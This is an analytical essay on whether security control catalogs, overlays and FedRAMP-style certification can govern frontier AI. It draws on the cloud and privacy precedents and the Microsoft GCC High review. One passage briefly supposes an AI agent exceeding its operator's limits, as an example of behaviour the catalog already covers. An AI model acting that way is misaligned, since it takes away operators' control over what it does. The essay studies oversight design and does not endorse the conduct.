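# Extending Security Control Catalogs to Advanced AI or Writing New Rules for It

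## Control catalogs, baselines and overlays

A security control is a safeguard that an organization must put in place, such as limiting each account on a computer system to the access it needs. Organizations usually select controls from a long general list, called a control catalog, rather than invent their own. When a new kind of technology appears, somebody usually publishes an overlay, which is a reusable set of changes to the catalog for one type of technology, data or setting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that keeps the best-known catalog, has begun to write overlays for artificial intelligence.

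People disagree about whether overlays are enough for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Supporters point out that a model is software on servers, and that governments and companies already know how to protect software, inspect it and decide whether to run it. Critics worry about harm from a model that nobody has hacked. If the danger lies in what the model itself can do, a clean security report on the servers may falsely reassure people. A regime, meaning a set of binding rules with their own enforcement, might then be better. Much of this dispute depends on what a catalog and an overlay can contain.

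### The catalog

The catalog is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), first published in 2005 and last revised in full in 2020, when NIST issued the fifth revision. Federal law, chiefly the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), makes a minimum set of its controls mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors operate for agencies. Intelligence and military command systems fall under separate instructions that draw on the same controls. State governments and private firms may use the catalog voluntarily, and NIST encourages them to. An AI developer therefore has to follow SP 800-53 when it runs a system for an agency or when a contract requires it, but not merely because it sells a model to the public.

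NIST describes the catalog as a toolbox, and no organization uses every control in it. It holds hundreds of controls in 20 families, each with a two-letter code. Some families are technical, like Access Control (AC). Others cover staff training, background checks, or locks and fire protection. Seventeen of the families match the minimum requirements in a federal standard from 2006. NIST extended the catalog to new subjects by adding the other three, on program management, personal data and supply chains, as new federal mandates arrived.

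NIST words nearly all of the controls without reference to any particular technology, so one list can serve both a payroll database and a weapons system. Because the wording is so general, someone who knows the technology has to work out what a control means for it.

Each control has five parts. The control statement prescribes what the organization must achieve. The discussion explains the control's purpose and gives examples that organizations may use as needed. The other parts are a list of related controls, the control enhancements, and references. An enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it, and an organization that selects one must also implement the base control.

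Assessors judge an organization's work against the completed control statement, and the discussion is only advisory. An overlay that adds AI advice to the discussion may influence a careful assessor, but it does not change the formal test. An overlay does change what the organization has to show if it adds an enhancement or sets a number in the statement.

Many control statements contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. Some blanks, such as how often to review user accounts, accept any value, while others offer a short menu. Once the organization fills in a blank, the value becomes part of the control.

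### Impact levels and baselines

To decide which controls a system needs, a federal agency first rates how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that users can reach it when they need it. Under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, which NIST issued in 2004, the agency rates each loss as low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The agency has to count effects on individuals, other organizations and the nation as well as on itself.

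A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives each system a single impact level equal to the highest of its three ratings, known as the "high water mark". A system rated moderate for confidentiality and low for the other two is a moderate-impact system. NIST uses the highest rating because the properties depend on one another. For example, an intruder who can alter the access rules can soon read the files.

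NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) then supplies a baseline for each impact level, which is the subset of the catalog that systems at that level use by default. A fourth baseline, for privacy, applies at every level. Many controls, such as threat hunting (the active search for intruders who have evaded existing defenses), are in no baseline, and an agency adopts them only by choice.

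NIST has no baseline above high, which matters for anyone applying the baselines to frontier AI. An optional enhancement lets an agency subdivide the levels and label a system "high-high", but no baseline includes that enhancement, and the finer label adds no default controls.

The baselines also rest on working assumptions. NIST drew them up for networked, general-purpose systems with several users, run by organizations that have the resources to implement the controls. It did not account for insider threats or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded attackers who pursue a target over a long period. Where such threats exist, NIST says, organizations will likely need more controls from the catalog. The developer of a frontier model is in that position because foreign intelligence services would plausibly like to steal the model's files, so even the high baseline would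 be only a starting point.

### Tailoring and overlays

NIST expects organizations to adjust a baseline, a process it calls tailoring. An organization can drop controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless networks where there are none. It can replace a control with a compensating one of comparable strength, such as extra physical security where a screen lock would interfere with a real-time operation. It also sets the values that controls leave open, adds controls for particular threats, writes more detailed instructions, and identifies common controls, which one part of the organization runs for many systems.

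An organization that tailors a baseline must account for every control in it and record its reason for removing any. It may not remove a control that a law or federal policy requires. It may consider cost and schedule, though, so tailoring involves weighing protection against convenience.

An overlay is a published, reusable set of tailoring decisions for one type of technology, data or setting. It saves organizations that need the same adjustments from each repeating the work. The federal definition that NIST uses covers controls, enhancements, guidance and other supporting information. It allows the result to be more or less stringent than the baseline, so an overlay can remove protections as well as add them. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, an overlay may start from the baselines or stand independently of them. An overlay cannot be a plan for a single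 system, because ordinary tailoring does that job.

Anyone can write an overlay. NIST keeps a public repository of them, and its *SCOR Submission Process* sets out the requirements for inclusion. An overlay must build on SP 800-53 controls, give criteria for deciding which systems it applies to, justify each control it selects or leaves out, and state how long it remains in effect. When NIST publishes a new revision of the catalog, it archives or removes any overlay that is not updated to match it within a year. NIST checks that a submission offers protection in proportion to the risk, but it posts the overlay "as is", without warranty, and leaves users solely responsible for judging whether it suits them. Inclusion in the repository is therefore weaker evidence of an overlay's suitability than outsiders may assume.

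### What an overlay is not

The terms in this field run together easily, and some arguments about AI go wrong because of it.

A baseline is the default set of controls for an impact level, whatever the technology. An overlay changes that default for a particular technology or setting, and several overlays can apply to the same system.

A framework is more general than a control catalog. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes an organization should reach, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and leaves the choice of safeguards to the organization. An executive order requires federal agencies to use it, but it is optional for others. An organization can use the framework to set its priorities and SP 800-53 to find controls that serve them.

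ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that passes an independent audit against it receives a certificate it can show to customers. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and the audit examines how it manages security risk within that scope. An AI developer can therefore hold a certificate without anyone having examined its models.

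A law binds the parties it covers whether or not they consent, and it usually sets penalties. An overlay becomes binding only when an agency adopts it or a contract or statute cites it, and a firm not covered by any of these can ignore it.

### One control from catalog to overlay

RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, belongs to the Risk Assessment family and shows how the layers fit together. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as an unpatched program. A scanner checks machines for known types of weakness.

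The control statement has six items. The organization must scan its system and applications regularly, and again when somebody reports a new vulnerability that may affect them. Its tools must follow common standards for naming flaws and measuring their severity. It must analyze the results, fix the genuine vulnerabilities, share what it learns with people who can use it, and choose tools that it can readily update.

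NIST leaves three main blanks in the text of RA-5: how often to scan, how quickly to fix what turns up, and whom to tell. One agency might write "every 30 days" for scans and "within 15 days" for repairs, another might write 90 and 60 days, and both would have RA-5 in place. For common controls, NIST warns that an organization relying on another organization's control should compare the parameters, because the same identifier does not guarantee the same protection.

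The discussion section of RA-5 notes that custom software may need other methods, such as source code analysis, and describes bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Neither is compulsory. The section also describes a channel through which the public can report vulnerabilities. This channel is compulsory for federal systems because every security baseline includes RA-5(11), the enhancement that requires it.

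In SP 800-53B, the low baseline contains RA-5 itself, the reporting channel, and an enhancement on updating the list of vulnerabilities. The moderate baseline adds privileged access for scanning tools so they can look deeper. The high baseline adds a check on what an outsider could discover about the system without breaking in. No baseline includes RA-5(8), under which the organization searches old logs to see whether anyone has already exploited a newly found weakness.

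Suppose, as an invented example, that satellite operators agree on an overlay. Their link to the spacecraft is slow and intermittent, and NIST lists sporadic bandwidth as an acceptable reason for tailoring. The overlay might direct operators to scan an identical copy of the system on the ground, require all of them to scan every 30 days, and add RA-5(8). An assessor of any satellite under the overlay would then check for scans every 30 days, even if the operator would have preferred a different interval.

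None of this changes the subject of RA-5, which is still a control for finding missing patches, open ports and faulty settings. NIST allows an overlay to extend a control with additional functions but cautions organizations against changing the control's intent when they add detail. The catalog does not settle whether testing a model for dangerous abilities would extend vulnerability scanning or be a different activity given the same name, and a good part of the case for or against AI overlays depends on the answer.

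### Authorization and the risk that remains

Selecting controls is one stage of a longer process, the Risk Management Framework, which federal policy requires agencies to follow. It has seven steps:

1. Prepare: the organization assigns roles and settles how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize: it rates the system under FIPS 199.
3. Select: it picks a baseline, applies any overlays and tailors the result.
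4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and documents them.
5. Assess: assessors check whether the controls work.
6. Authorize: a senior official decides whether the system may operate.
7. Monitor: the organization watches the controls and the surrounding threats for as long as the system runs.

NIST treats authorization as a named official's formal decision to accept a system's residual risk and let the system operate. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied, and it is never zero. If an assessment finds a weakness, the organization can fix it, accept it with a justification, transfer the risk to someone else or avoid the risk. If a fix will take time, the organization writes a plan with deadlines. A system can enter service with known flaws if the official judges the risk acceptable.

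Assessors have traditionally marked controls one at a time, as satisfied or not satisfied. NIST points out that a failed control may not weaken the overall protection an organization needs, and it recommends looking at groups of controls that work together. It seems just as important that satisfying every control in a group does not prove that the group achieves its purpose.

NIST separates functionality, which is what a safeguard does, from assurance, which is justified confidence that the safeguard exists and works as intended. For RA-5, the vulnerability scanning control, the functionality is the scanning and the repairs. The assurance comes from scan reports, repair records and perhaps authorized testers who try to exploit weaknesses the scanner should have caught. The strength of a safeguard and the quality of the evidence for it can vary independently.

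Evidence also provides assurance about particular claims, such as the claim that an agency patches its servers on time. Similarly, NIST says that a measurement of trustworthiness is only as meaningful as the requirements behind it, which have to be complete, clearly defined and possible to assess accurately. False assurance, meaning more confidence from a passed assessment than the assessment could justify, tends to begin when one of those conditions fails.

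### Two assumptions behind the catalog

The catalog's security controls are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. FIPS 199 likewise measures harm by what would follow from losing one of the three. This works well for most computer systems. A hospital database, for example, causes the most harm when someone steals it, corrupts it or shuts it down.

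An AI model can cause harm without stolen data or an outage. For example, a chatbot that answers questions from public documents might also give competent help to someone planning an attack. On a straightforward reading of FIPS 199, the system could still rate as low impact, because the rating doesn't account for what the chatbot can do for a malicious but authorized user. Theft of the model's files, by contrast, is a loss of confidentiality, and the catalog has many controls that address it.

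The boundary is less sharp than critics sometimes suggest. NIST sums up its list of what security programs guard against as "unauthorized activity or system behavior", and an AI agent that exceeds its operator's limits fits that phrase fairly well. A defender of overlays can fairly claim that misbehaving agents already fall within the catalog's scope, even if NIST mostly had human intruders in mind. The argument is much harder to make for harm that results from permitted use.

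The other assumption is that the organization operating the system decides how much risk is acceptable. It rates the system's impact, fills in most of the blanks and tailors the controls, and one of its own officials accepts the residual risk. Under RA-7, the control on responding to risk, the organization responds in line with its own risk tolerance. Federal policy sets some limits. For instance, the Office of Management and Budget can forbid agencies to tailor particular controls, and the official who accepts the risk must weigh risks to other organizations and the nation.

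Leaving the decision to the operator is sensible when the operator knows the system best and would suffer most of the loss if something went wrong. It is harder to defend when the loss would fall on strangers. A private AI developer that adopts the catalog voluntarily could follow every step, record its reasons and still accept, on everyone else's behalf, a risk that few of them would agree to, because the framework has no step at which an outsider can refuse.

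### Three options for AI

Governments that want to extend an existing control catalog can write an overlay. This is the quickest route, since any community of interest can write one and it fits into assessments that organizations already carry out. An overlay keeps the catalog's concept of harm and still lets the operator accept risk.

A revision can add controls or whole families to a catalog. NIST periodically revises its catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and puts proposed changes through public review. The last two full revisions came seven years apart, while a minor release in August 2025 added a few controls and changed others. A revision can bring in subjects that an overlay would have to fit under existing headings, but it does not by itself make anyone act. Threat hunting, for example, has been in the catalog since 2020 and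 binds only organizations that select it or whose contracts or policies require it.

A legislature or regulator can instead create a new regime, with rules on whom it covers, what they must do, who checks and what happens if they fail to comply. It can then reach private developers and take the final decision about risk away from them. But it first has to find political support, and it has to write requirements for a technology that may have changed by the time the rules take effect.

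A government can also combine the two approaches. FISMA binds federal agencies by statute and leaves the list of safeguards to NIST. A law on frontier AI could likewise leave its safeguards to an overlay or a new family of controls.

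## Cloud services: the FedRAMP precedent

Cloud computing is the closest precedent for adapting a control catalog to a new technology. Some of the assumptions behind NIST's catalog did not hold for cloud services, and the US government responded by adjusting the catalog and building the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) around it. FedRAMP dates from 2011, so there is a long record of how this approach has worked.

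### What the cloud changed

An agency that runs its own servers can inspect them whenever it likes. When it uses the cloud, it rents computing from a company over the internet. The company stores the agency's data in its own data centers, often on the same hardware as other customers' data and separated from it only by software.

The catalog already had a control, SC-4, against information passing between users through shared resources, so shared hardware mostly made an old problem bigger. Dividing the security work between agency and provider was harder. Under RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, an agency that rents bare virtual machines has to scan the operating systems it installs on them, while the provider scans the physical servers underneath. If the agency buys a finished email service, the provider does nearly all the scanning and the agency mainly decides who gets an account.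 Each side can wrongly assume that the other is covering something, and the agency usually can't check the provider's work.

### How FedRAMP adapted the catalog

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes read the same federal requirements differently, according to ProPublica. The Obama administration wanted agencies to move to the cloud quickly, so it created FedRAMP, a shared process with the motto "do once, use many times".

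FedRAMP built its baselines by tailoring NIST's, so they are effectively overlays. Its 2023 versions contained 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high, according to *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult. NIST's own baselines contain 149, 287 and 370, so FedRAMP added 7, 36 and 40 controls, an increase of at most about an eighth.

FedRAMP also filled in most of the blanks that NIST leaves to each organization. Every provider then had to meet the same values, so an agency could compare two services without checking which values each had chosen. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), the values generally came from standards that the defense and homeland security departments agreed on before they used commercial clouds. FedRAMP also reported that hardly any provider tried to exceed them,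 so a rule to do something at least every 30 days became a target of 30 days, even for companies that might do it daily elsewhere. In June 2026, FedRAMP decided to drop most of the fixed values and let providers state their own. That may encourage better practice, but it gives up some uniformity.

The provider wrote a security plan explaining how it met each control and which duties fell to the customer. An independent assessment firm then checked the service. FedRAMP accredits these firms, but the provider chooses and pays them. A sponsoring agency, or for some services a joint board of federal officials, reviewed the result. FedRAMP then did a final check and listed the product on its public marketplace.

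Other agencies could then reuse the assessment. The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires them to presume that it is adequate, as the government's advisory committee on secure cloud services noted in a letter (FSCAC, 2023), but each agency still makes its own authorization decision. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" because many people mistook it for a government-wide acceptance of risk, as the program explains in *What's Changing in 2026*. FedRAMP also replaced the low, moderate and high labels with Classes B, C and D, and added an entry-level Class A.

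### Times and costs

In a review of its fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that its process had become slow. When that year began in October 2024, a little more than 350 cloud services had completed the process in 13 years. Final review took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and a newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years if it found an agency to sponsor it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change to an existing product took another 4 to 12 months.

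Over the following year FedRAMP cleared the backlog, cut final review to under 30 days and completed 131 authorizations under the traditional process. Some of the gain came from a decision by FedRAMP's board that final review should check whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. Because the review became narrower, review times before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

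Costs are harder to establish. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP has an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and roughly two dozen employees. Providers pay for their assessors and for the staff who prepare the evidence. In January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) asked for public comment on the reporting of assessment costs. The requirements also in effect forced providers to build separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP itself described as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones.

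### Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP handled Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), the version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. It drew on internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after its staff and an assessor hired by Microsoft had reviewed it. FedRAMP received the package that April and should have had little left to do, since all three reviewers were meant to apply the same requirements.

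FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happens. The reviewers never got beyond Exchange. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

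The assessors seem to have struggled too. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft hired, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew a firm might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report. Kratos disputes this account. It says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams and that Kratos would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet.

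In October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review of Microsoft's GCC High and told the company it would have to start over. By then, refusing authorization had become difficult because agencies were allowed to deploy GCC High during the review, and it had spread to other departments and defense contractors. At a December meeting, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft.

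A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which examined two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems, including with vulnerability scanning and timely repairs, both of which RA-5 requires. Its summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. The team had reasoned that refusal would disrupt agencies already using the product and that an authorization with conditions would be more beneficial. FedRAMP attached a cover report warning agencies about unknown risks.

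Microsoft's liaison, John Bergin, told ProPublica that the company could not satisfy the request for diagrams because FedRAMP had no standard for them. He also argued that FedRAMP should have raised any doubts about the assessor's work with the assessor, which it had accredited. His objection about the missing standard is fair, although FedRAMP did send Microsoft a template, and Microsoft's competitors apparently managed to provide diagrams. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice president, called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive", and added that FedRAMP authorizations normally include plans for dealing with residual items.

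FedRAMP's parent agency, the General Services Administration, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is secure enough, but gives agencies the information to decide for themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the White House budget office's 2024 memo on FedRAMP, which called for an expert program that can "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. ProPublica also found that agencies often lack the staff to do thorough reviews themselves, so the decision may rest on the claims of the provider and the firm it pays.

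The reporting establishes only that reviewers still could not tell, after more than four years, whether data in GCC High traveled unencrypted, and that the product was approved anyway. Written plans can also omit things that nobody thinks to ask about. The plan Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention that engineers in China helped maintain its systems. Microsoft says it told department officials before 2020, but a department employee told ProPublica that officials learned of it from the newsroom's reporting in 2025. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

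### From narratives to indicators

FedRAMP launched a replacement process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under the older path, called Rev5 after the catalog's fifth revision, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control. Under 20x, the provider shows that it achieves a shorter list of outcomes, the Key Security Indicators. It supplies much of the evidence as machine-readable data, taken from the running system where possible.

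Legally, this is closer to an overlay than to a break with the catalog. When FedRAMP (2025) published the first indicators, it cited the passage in a White House circular that allows agencies to write overlays, along with NIST's advice to group controls that serve a common purpose. The current list, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has 46 indicators in ten groups, and nearly every indicator is listed with its related SP 800-53 controls.

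One of the 46 indicators, KSI-SVC-SIN, covers the question that reviewers could not answer about GCC High. It reads, "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification." FedRAMP links it to 19 controls and enhancements, four of which matter most.

| Control | What it requires | What the organization fills in |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8 | Protect information in transit | Whether to protect secrecy, integrity or both |
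| SC-8(1) | Use cryptography to do so | Whether to prevent disclosure, detect changes or both |
| SC-13 | Use suitable cryptography | The uses, and the type for each |
| SC-28 | Protect stored information | Which information, and whether to protect secrecy, integrity or both |

Under Rev5, the provider writes an account of each control and the assessor examines them one by one. Under 20x, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the provider documents the measures it relies on for the whole outcome and must supply evidence that they are in place and that they work.

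Suppose a provider says it encrypts all traffic between its servers. It could give the assessor the code that configures those connections, which shows that the setting exists. It could also run a program that repeatedly tries to connect without encryption and records that every attempt is refused, which shows that the setting works. The assessor must examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to repeat their checks on machines every three or seven days, depending on the level.

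This is better evidence than a yearly narrative because it comes from the system and a false claim is more likely to fail a test. But it still depends on knowing what to test, and the program in the example can try only the connections on its list. The problem with GCC High was that outsiders could not get a full account of the paths data took, and an automated check of the known paths would not have found the others.

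The new wording is also looser than the controls. The phrase "or otherwise secured" allows a provider to argue for something other than encryption, and FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption. Some indicators can't be checked by machine, such as whether executives support the provider's security goals. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells its customers that some indicators rest on documented processes, executives' attestations or human judgment.

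### The pilots and the end of Rev5

FedRAMP tested the idea twice. The first pilot, at the low level, ran from April to September 2025 and drew 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP managed to review 13. The *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded that indicators could show a service's security in near real time. It also found that quality varied from extremely good to "terribly confusing", and that independent assessment would have to change entirely.

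The second pilot, at the moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP restricted it mainly to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services to which it gave priority, and certain compliance tools. FedRAMP (2026) reported that automated checks fitted into providers' existing systems, but that assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. That gap is serious because the assessor's testing replaces the written account. These are also the program's judgments of its own pilots. They show that the method is workable and popular with providers, but they include no comparison of how many weaknesses each method finds.

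FedRAMP opened its 20x program more widely with its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect on July 4. By early November it had granted the first full Class C certification, to the AI search company Perplexity (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Seven other products held the new entry-level Class A certificate. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held certificates from the 20x pilots, and nearly 100 products, some of them Anthropic's, had begun the process. No product had a 20x certificate at Class D, the class closest to the old "high" level.

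The older path is closing in stages:

- On January 1, 2027, FedRAMP begins to enforce the 2026 rules, including for Rev5 services. Most existing ones must comply at their first independent assessment completed after that date.
- On June 11, 2027, it stops accepting new Rev5 certifications. A complete package must be under active FedRAMP review by then, as FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027* explains.
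- Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least December 31, 2028, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions.

Products like GCC High may be the last to move to 20x, which FedRAMP designed for services built for the cloud from the start. GCC High grew out of decades-old software. As of its phased plan from May 2026, FedRAMP had not decided what would happen to services that are not cloud-native.

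Under 20x, only FedRAMP can grant the initial certificate, so no sponsoring agency has a stake in the outcome the way the Justice Department did with GCC High. But the provider still hires the assessor. Assessors also no longer produce risk ratings, according to the assessment firm Schellman, which leaves more of that judgment to agencies that often lack the staff for it.

### How far the cloud case carries over

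Cloud services changed who holds the machines and who carries out each safeguard, but people still mainly feared that somebody would steal the data, alter it or cut off access to it. A modest number of extra controls was therefore enough, and most of FedRAMP's effort went into settling who has to prove what to whom. This is good evidence that a catalog can be extended to cover a new division of responsibility, but weak evidence that it can be extended to cover a new kind of harm, because the harms people feared stayed much the same.

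AI products are now going through FedRAMP. An agency that uses a chatbot needs to protect its data just as it does with email, and the certificate is suited to that. Its 46 indicators cover things like encryption, access, logging and backups, but not what the model could help an authorized user do.

Reviewers of GCC High knew what evidence to ask for and asked early, but they didn't get it. By the time they refused, too many agencies depended on the product for the refusal to hold. The case, which critics of compliance sometimes cite first, doesn't show that the catalog lacked the right controls. NIST's high baseline already included encryption in transit and vulnerability scanning. A new regime for AI could fail as the GCC High review did if its inspectors had to rely on what a developer chose to show them, or if they began work after the model was in wide use.

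An overlay can't fix either weakness, because it doesn't govern who pays the assessor or whether customers may start using a product before the review ends. Those rules have to come from a statute or a binding policy, and FedRAMP needed both. Even so, GAO, Congress's audit agency, had to recommend that the White House budget office hold agencies accountable for using the program, and the office set up a process for that only in July 2024. The cloud precedent therefore combines a catalog with law, and whatever FedRAMP achieved shouldn't be credited to the catalog alone.

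FedRAMP's power over companies comes entirely from federal purchasing, so it applies only to providers that want to sell to the government, and only to the service they are selling. An AI developer could hold a FedRAMP certification for its chatbot while training a far more capable model that the program never examines.

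## Privacy: harm from authorized use of data

Privacy is harder to cover in a control catalog than cloud computing was. An organization can keep personal data secure and still harm people by what it does with the data. Controls that keep intruders out don't prevent this, because the system's owner has authorized the processing. NIST has been trying to fit this kind of harm into its catalog, SP 800-53, since 2011.

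### Problematic data actions

NIST's clearest account of the problem came fairly late, in *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (NISTIR 8062) by Brooks, Garcia and colleagues (2017), which compared two models of risk. In the security model, somebody does something unauthorized, and information or a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. In what the report calls the byproduct model, the organization processes personal information as planned, and people suffer as a side effect. For example, a benefits agency may stigmatize applicants by how much it asks about them, and a traveler who can't correct an inaccurate record may have trouble boarding planes.

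Better security doesn't solve such problems and sometimes adds to them, since a tool that constantly monitors network activity also records things about people that have nothing to do with security. The harm can also arise at a stage of processing outside the boundary an official authorized, such as the original data collection.

The report's main example is the smart meter, which records a household's electricity use in fine detail. Anyone who analyzes the readings can work out when people are home and which appliances they use. Some communities resisted the meters, largely because of what the readings revealed and less because they expected the data to be stolen from the utility.

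A security assessor looks for threats and for vulnerabilities that the threats could exploit. The meter is meant to take readings, so the assessor would probably not count this as a threat. Brooks and colleagues considered stretching the word "threat" to cover it but decided that this would cause confusion, so they proposed the term "problematic data action" instead. A data action is any operation that a system performs on personal information, such as collecting, combining or sharing it. It is problematic if it "causes an adverse effect, or problem, for individuals".

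To apply this to the meter, the utility would first list its data actions. For example, the meter takes a reading every few minutes and sends it to the utility, which stores and analyzes it. For each action, the utility would estimate how likely it is to cause a problem for a typical customer and how serious the problem would be. Surveys or focus groups can help, because much depends on what customers expect. Frequent collection would probably stand out as a risk, since customers may lose trust in the utility or behave differently at home. The utility could then look for a way to reduce the problem while keeping the system working. If the utility bills monthly and doesn't need finer data to run the grid, the meter could send one total a month.

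The method is weakest at estimating impact. Only individuals experience a privacy problem, and they experience it differently, so Brooks and colleagues suggested that agencies use proxies such as their own legal expenses, lost reputation or people's reluctance to use a service. These proxies could badly understate the harm where people have no alternative to the service or don't know what happens to their data. Although the report gave NIST a new concept of harm, the agency operating the system still decides which consequences are unacceptable, and it weighs them against the benefits to its mission.

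### The privacy appendix

NIST had begun adding privacy controls to the catalog six years before it published this account. Its *Privacy Control Catalog* (2011) was a draft of what became Appendix J of the catalog's fourth revision in 2013. When NIST announced the draft, its adviser Ari Schwartz called strong standardized controls essential to building "measurable privacy compliance". When NIST announced the full revision in 2012, Ron Ross, who led its work on the federal security law, gave another reason: "Privacy and security are complementary, so we decided to combine them".

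An interagency group of privacy officers wrote the *Privacy Control Catalog*, which had eight families of controls, one for each of the Fair Information Practice Principles. These principles grew out of a 1973 government report on computerized records and include transparency, consent and collecting no more data than necessary. The catalog included controls on people's access to their own records and on redress.

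The principles were a respectable foundation, but they had known flaws. Brooks and colleagues quote Stuart Shapiro of the research organization MITRE, who wrote in 2012 that the principles allow an organization to collect and use personal data for practically any reason. He added that they encourage people to look for violations of a principle instead of effects on individuals. Controls organized around the principles were likely to inherit both problems.

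### The overlays for national security systems

National security systems follow Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) rather than the civilian baselines. In 2015 a team of federal privacy and security staff published the Privacy Overlays as an attachment to that instruction. *Need a Way to Talk to Security?*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that the overlays took three and a half years to write and became mandatory for all CNSS member agencies. It recommends them as a way for privacy staff to talk to their security colleagues.

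The overlays specify controls for systems that hold personal or health information. They grade personal information by the harm that a loss of confidentiality would cause. This grading fits the catalog's original idea of harm, but it does little to protect the household with the smart meter, because the utility is entitled to see that household's data.

The Department of Commerce's *Privacy Overlays*, a version for its own systems, explains that technology and threats have both changed since the Privacy Act of 1974 first required agencies to safeguard records. It says the overlays support but do not supersede the requirements of privacy law.

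### The merged catalog

In July 2016 the White House budget office revised Circular A-130, its policy on managing federal information. It told agencies to apply NIST's Risk Management Framework to their privacy programs and to manage privacy risk beyond mere compliance with the law. Appendix J was poorly suited to this, and NIST (2016) listed its faults in a discussion draft for a public workshop:

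- Many of its controls resembled rules for running a program, and they came with little guidance on technical measures. People therefore tended to see privacy as work for lawyers and policy staff, and engineers lacked a prompt to build it into systems.
- Some controls duplicated security controls. Both parts of the catalog had a family on auditing, for instance, which made it unclear who was responsible.
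- The catalog did not warn agencies when a security control, such as monitoring or identity checks, could itself create a privacy risk.

NIST responded by merging the two sets of controls. Its summary of the draft fifth revision describes a single unified catalog with a new family, Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency (PT). In the final 2020 version, that family has 21 controls and enhancements on subjects such as consent, privacy notices and the purposes of processing. NIST placed other privacy controls in existing families, such as the one for training.

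It also gave privacy its own baseline. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an unofficial listing, includes 96 controls and enhancements in that baseline, 13 of them from the PT family. The baseline applies at every impact level, which makes sense because authorized processing involves none of the losses that impact levels measure. The disadvantage is that a mailing list and a genetic database start with the same privacy controls, so the agency has to tailor them to account for the difference.

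The privacy baseline also has less legal force than the security baselines. In its guide to the baselines, NIST notes that neither statute nor Circular A-130 requires agencies to use the privacy baseline, though they must use a minimum set of controls from the catalog. An agency that used only a security baseline would miss PT-3, the control on purposes. CSF Tools' *PT-3*, another unofficial reference, lists it in the privacy baseline but in none of the three security baselines. CNSS (2022) has since adopted a privacy baseline for national security systems.

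Some of the technical ideas from the workshop stayed optional. NIST had suggested an enhancement that would let people log in under a pseudonym, and Revision 5 has one for pseudonymous identifiers. But the privacy baseline includes no controls from the identification and authentication family, so agencies get this safeguard only if they choose to add it.

### What the controls left to the law

NIST wrote in its 2011 draft that privacy depends on appropriate legislation and policies as well as controls. Its definitions reflect the same dependence. NIST defines a security control by the properties it protects, but it defines a privacy control as a safeguard that manages privacy risks and ensures compliance with applicable privacy requirements, which someone else has to write.

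PT-3 lets each organization define the purposes for which it processes personal information. The current text, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency (PT)*, requires the organization to document those purposes, describe them in its public notices, restrict processing to compatible uses, and monitor changes. FedRAMP set parameter values for many of the controls in its own cloud baselines, but it sets none in the PT family.

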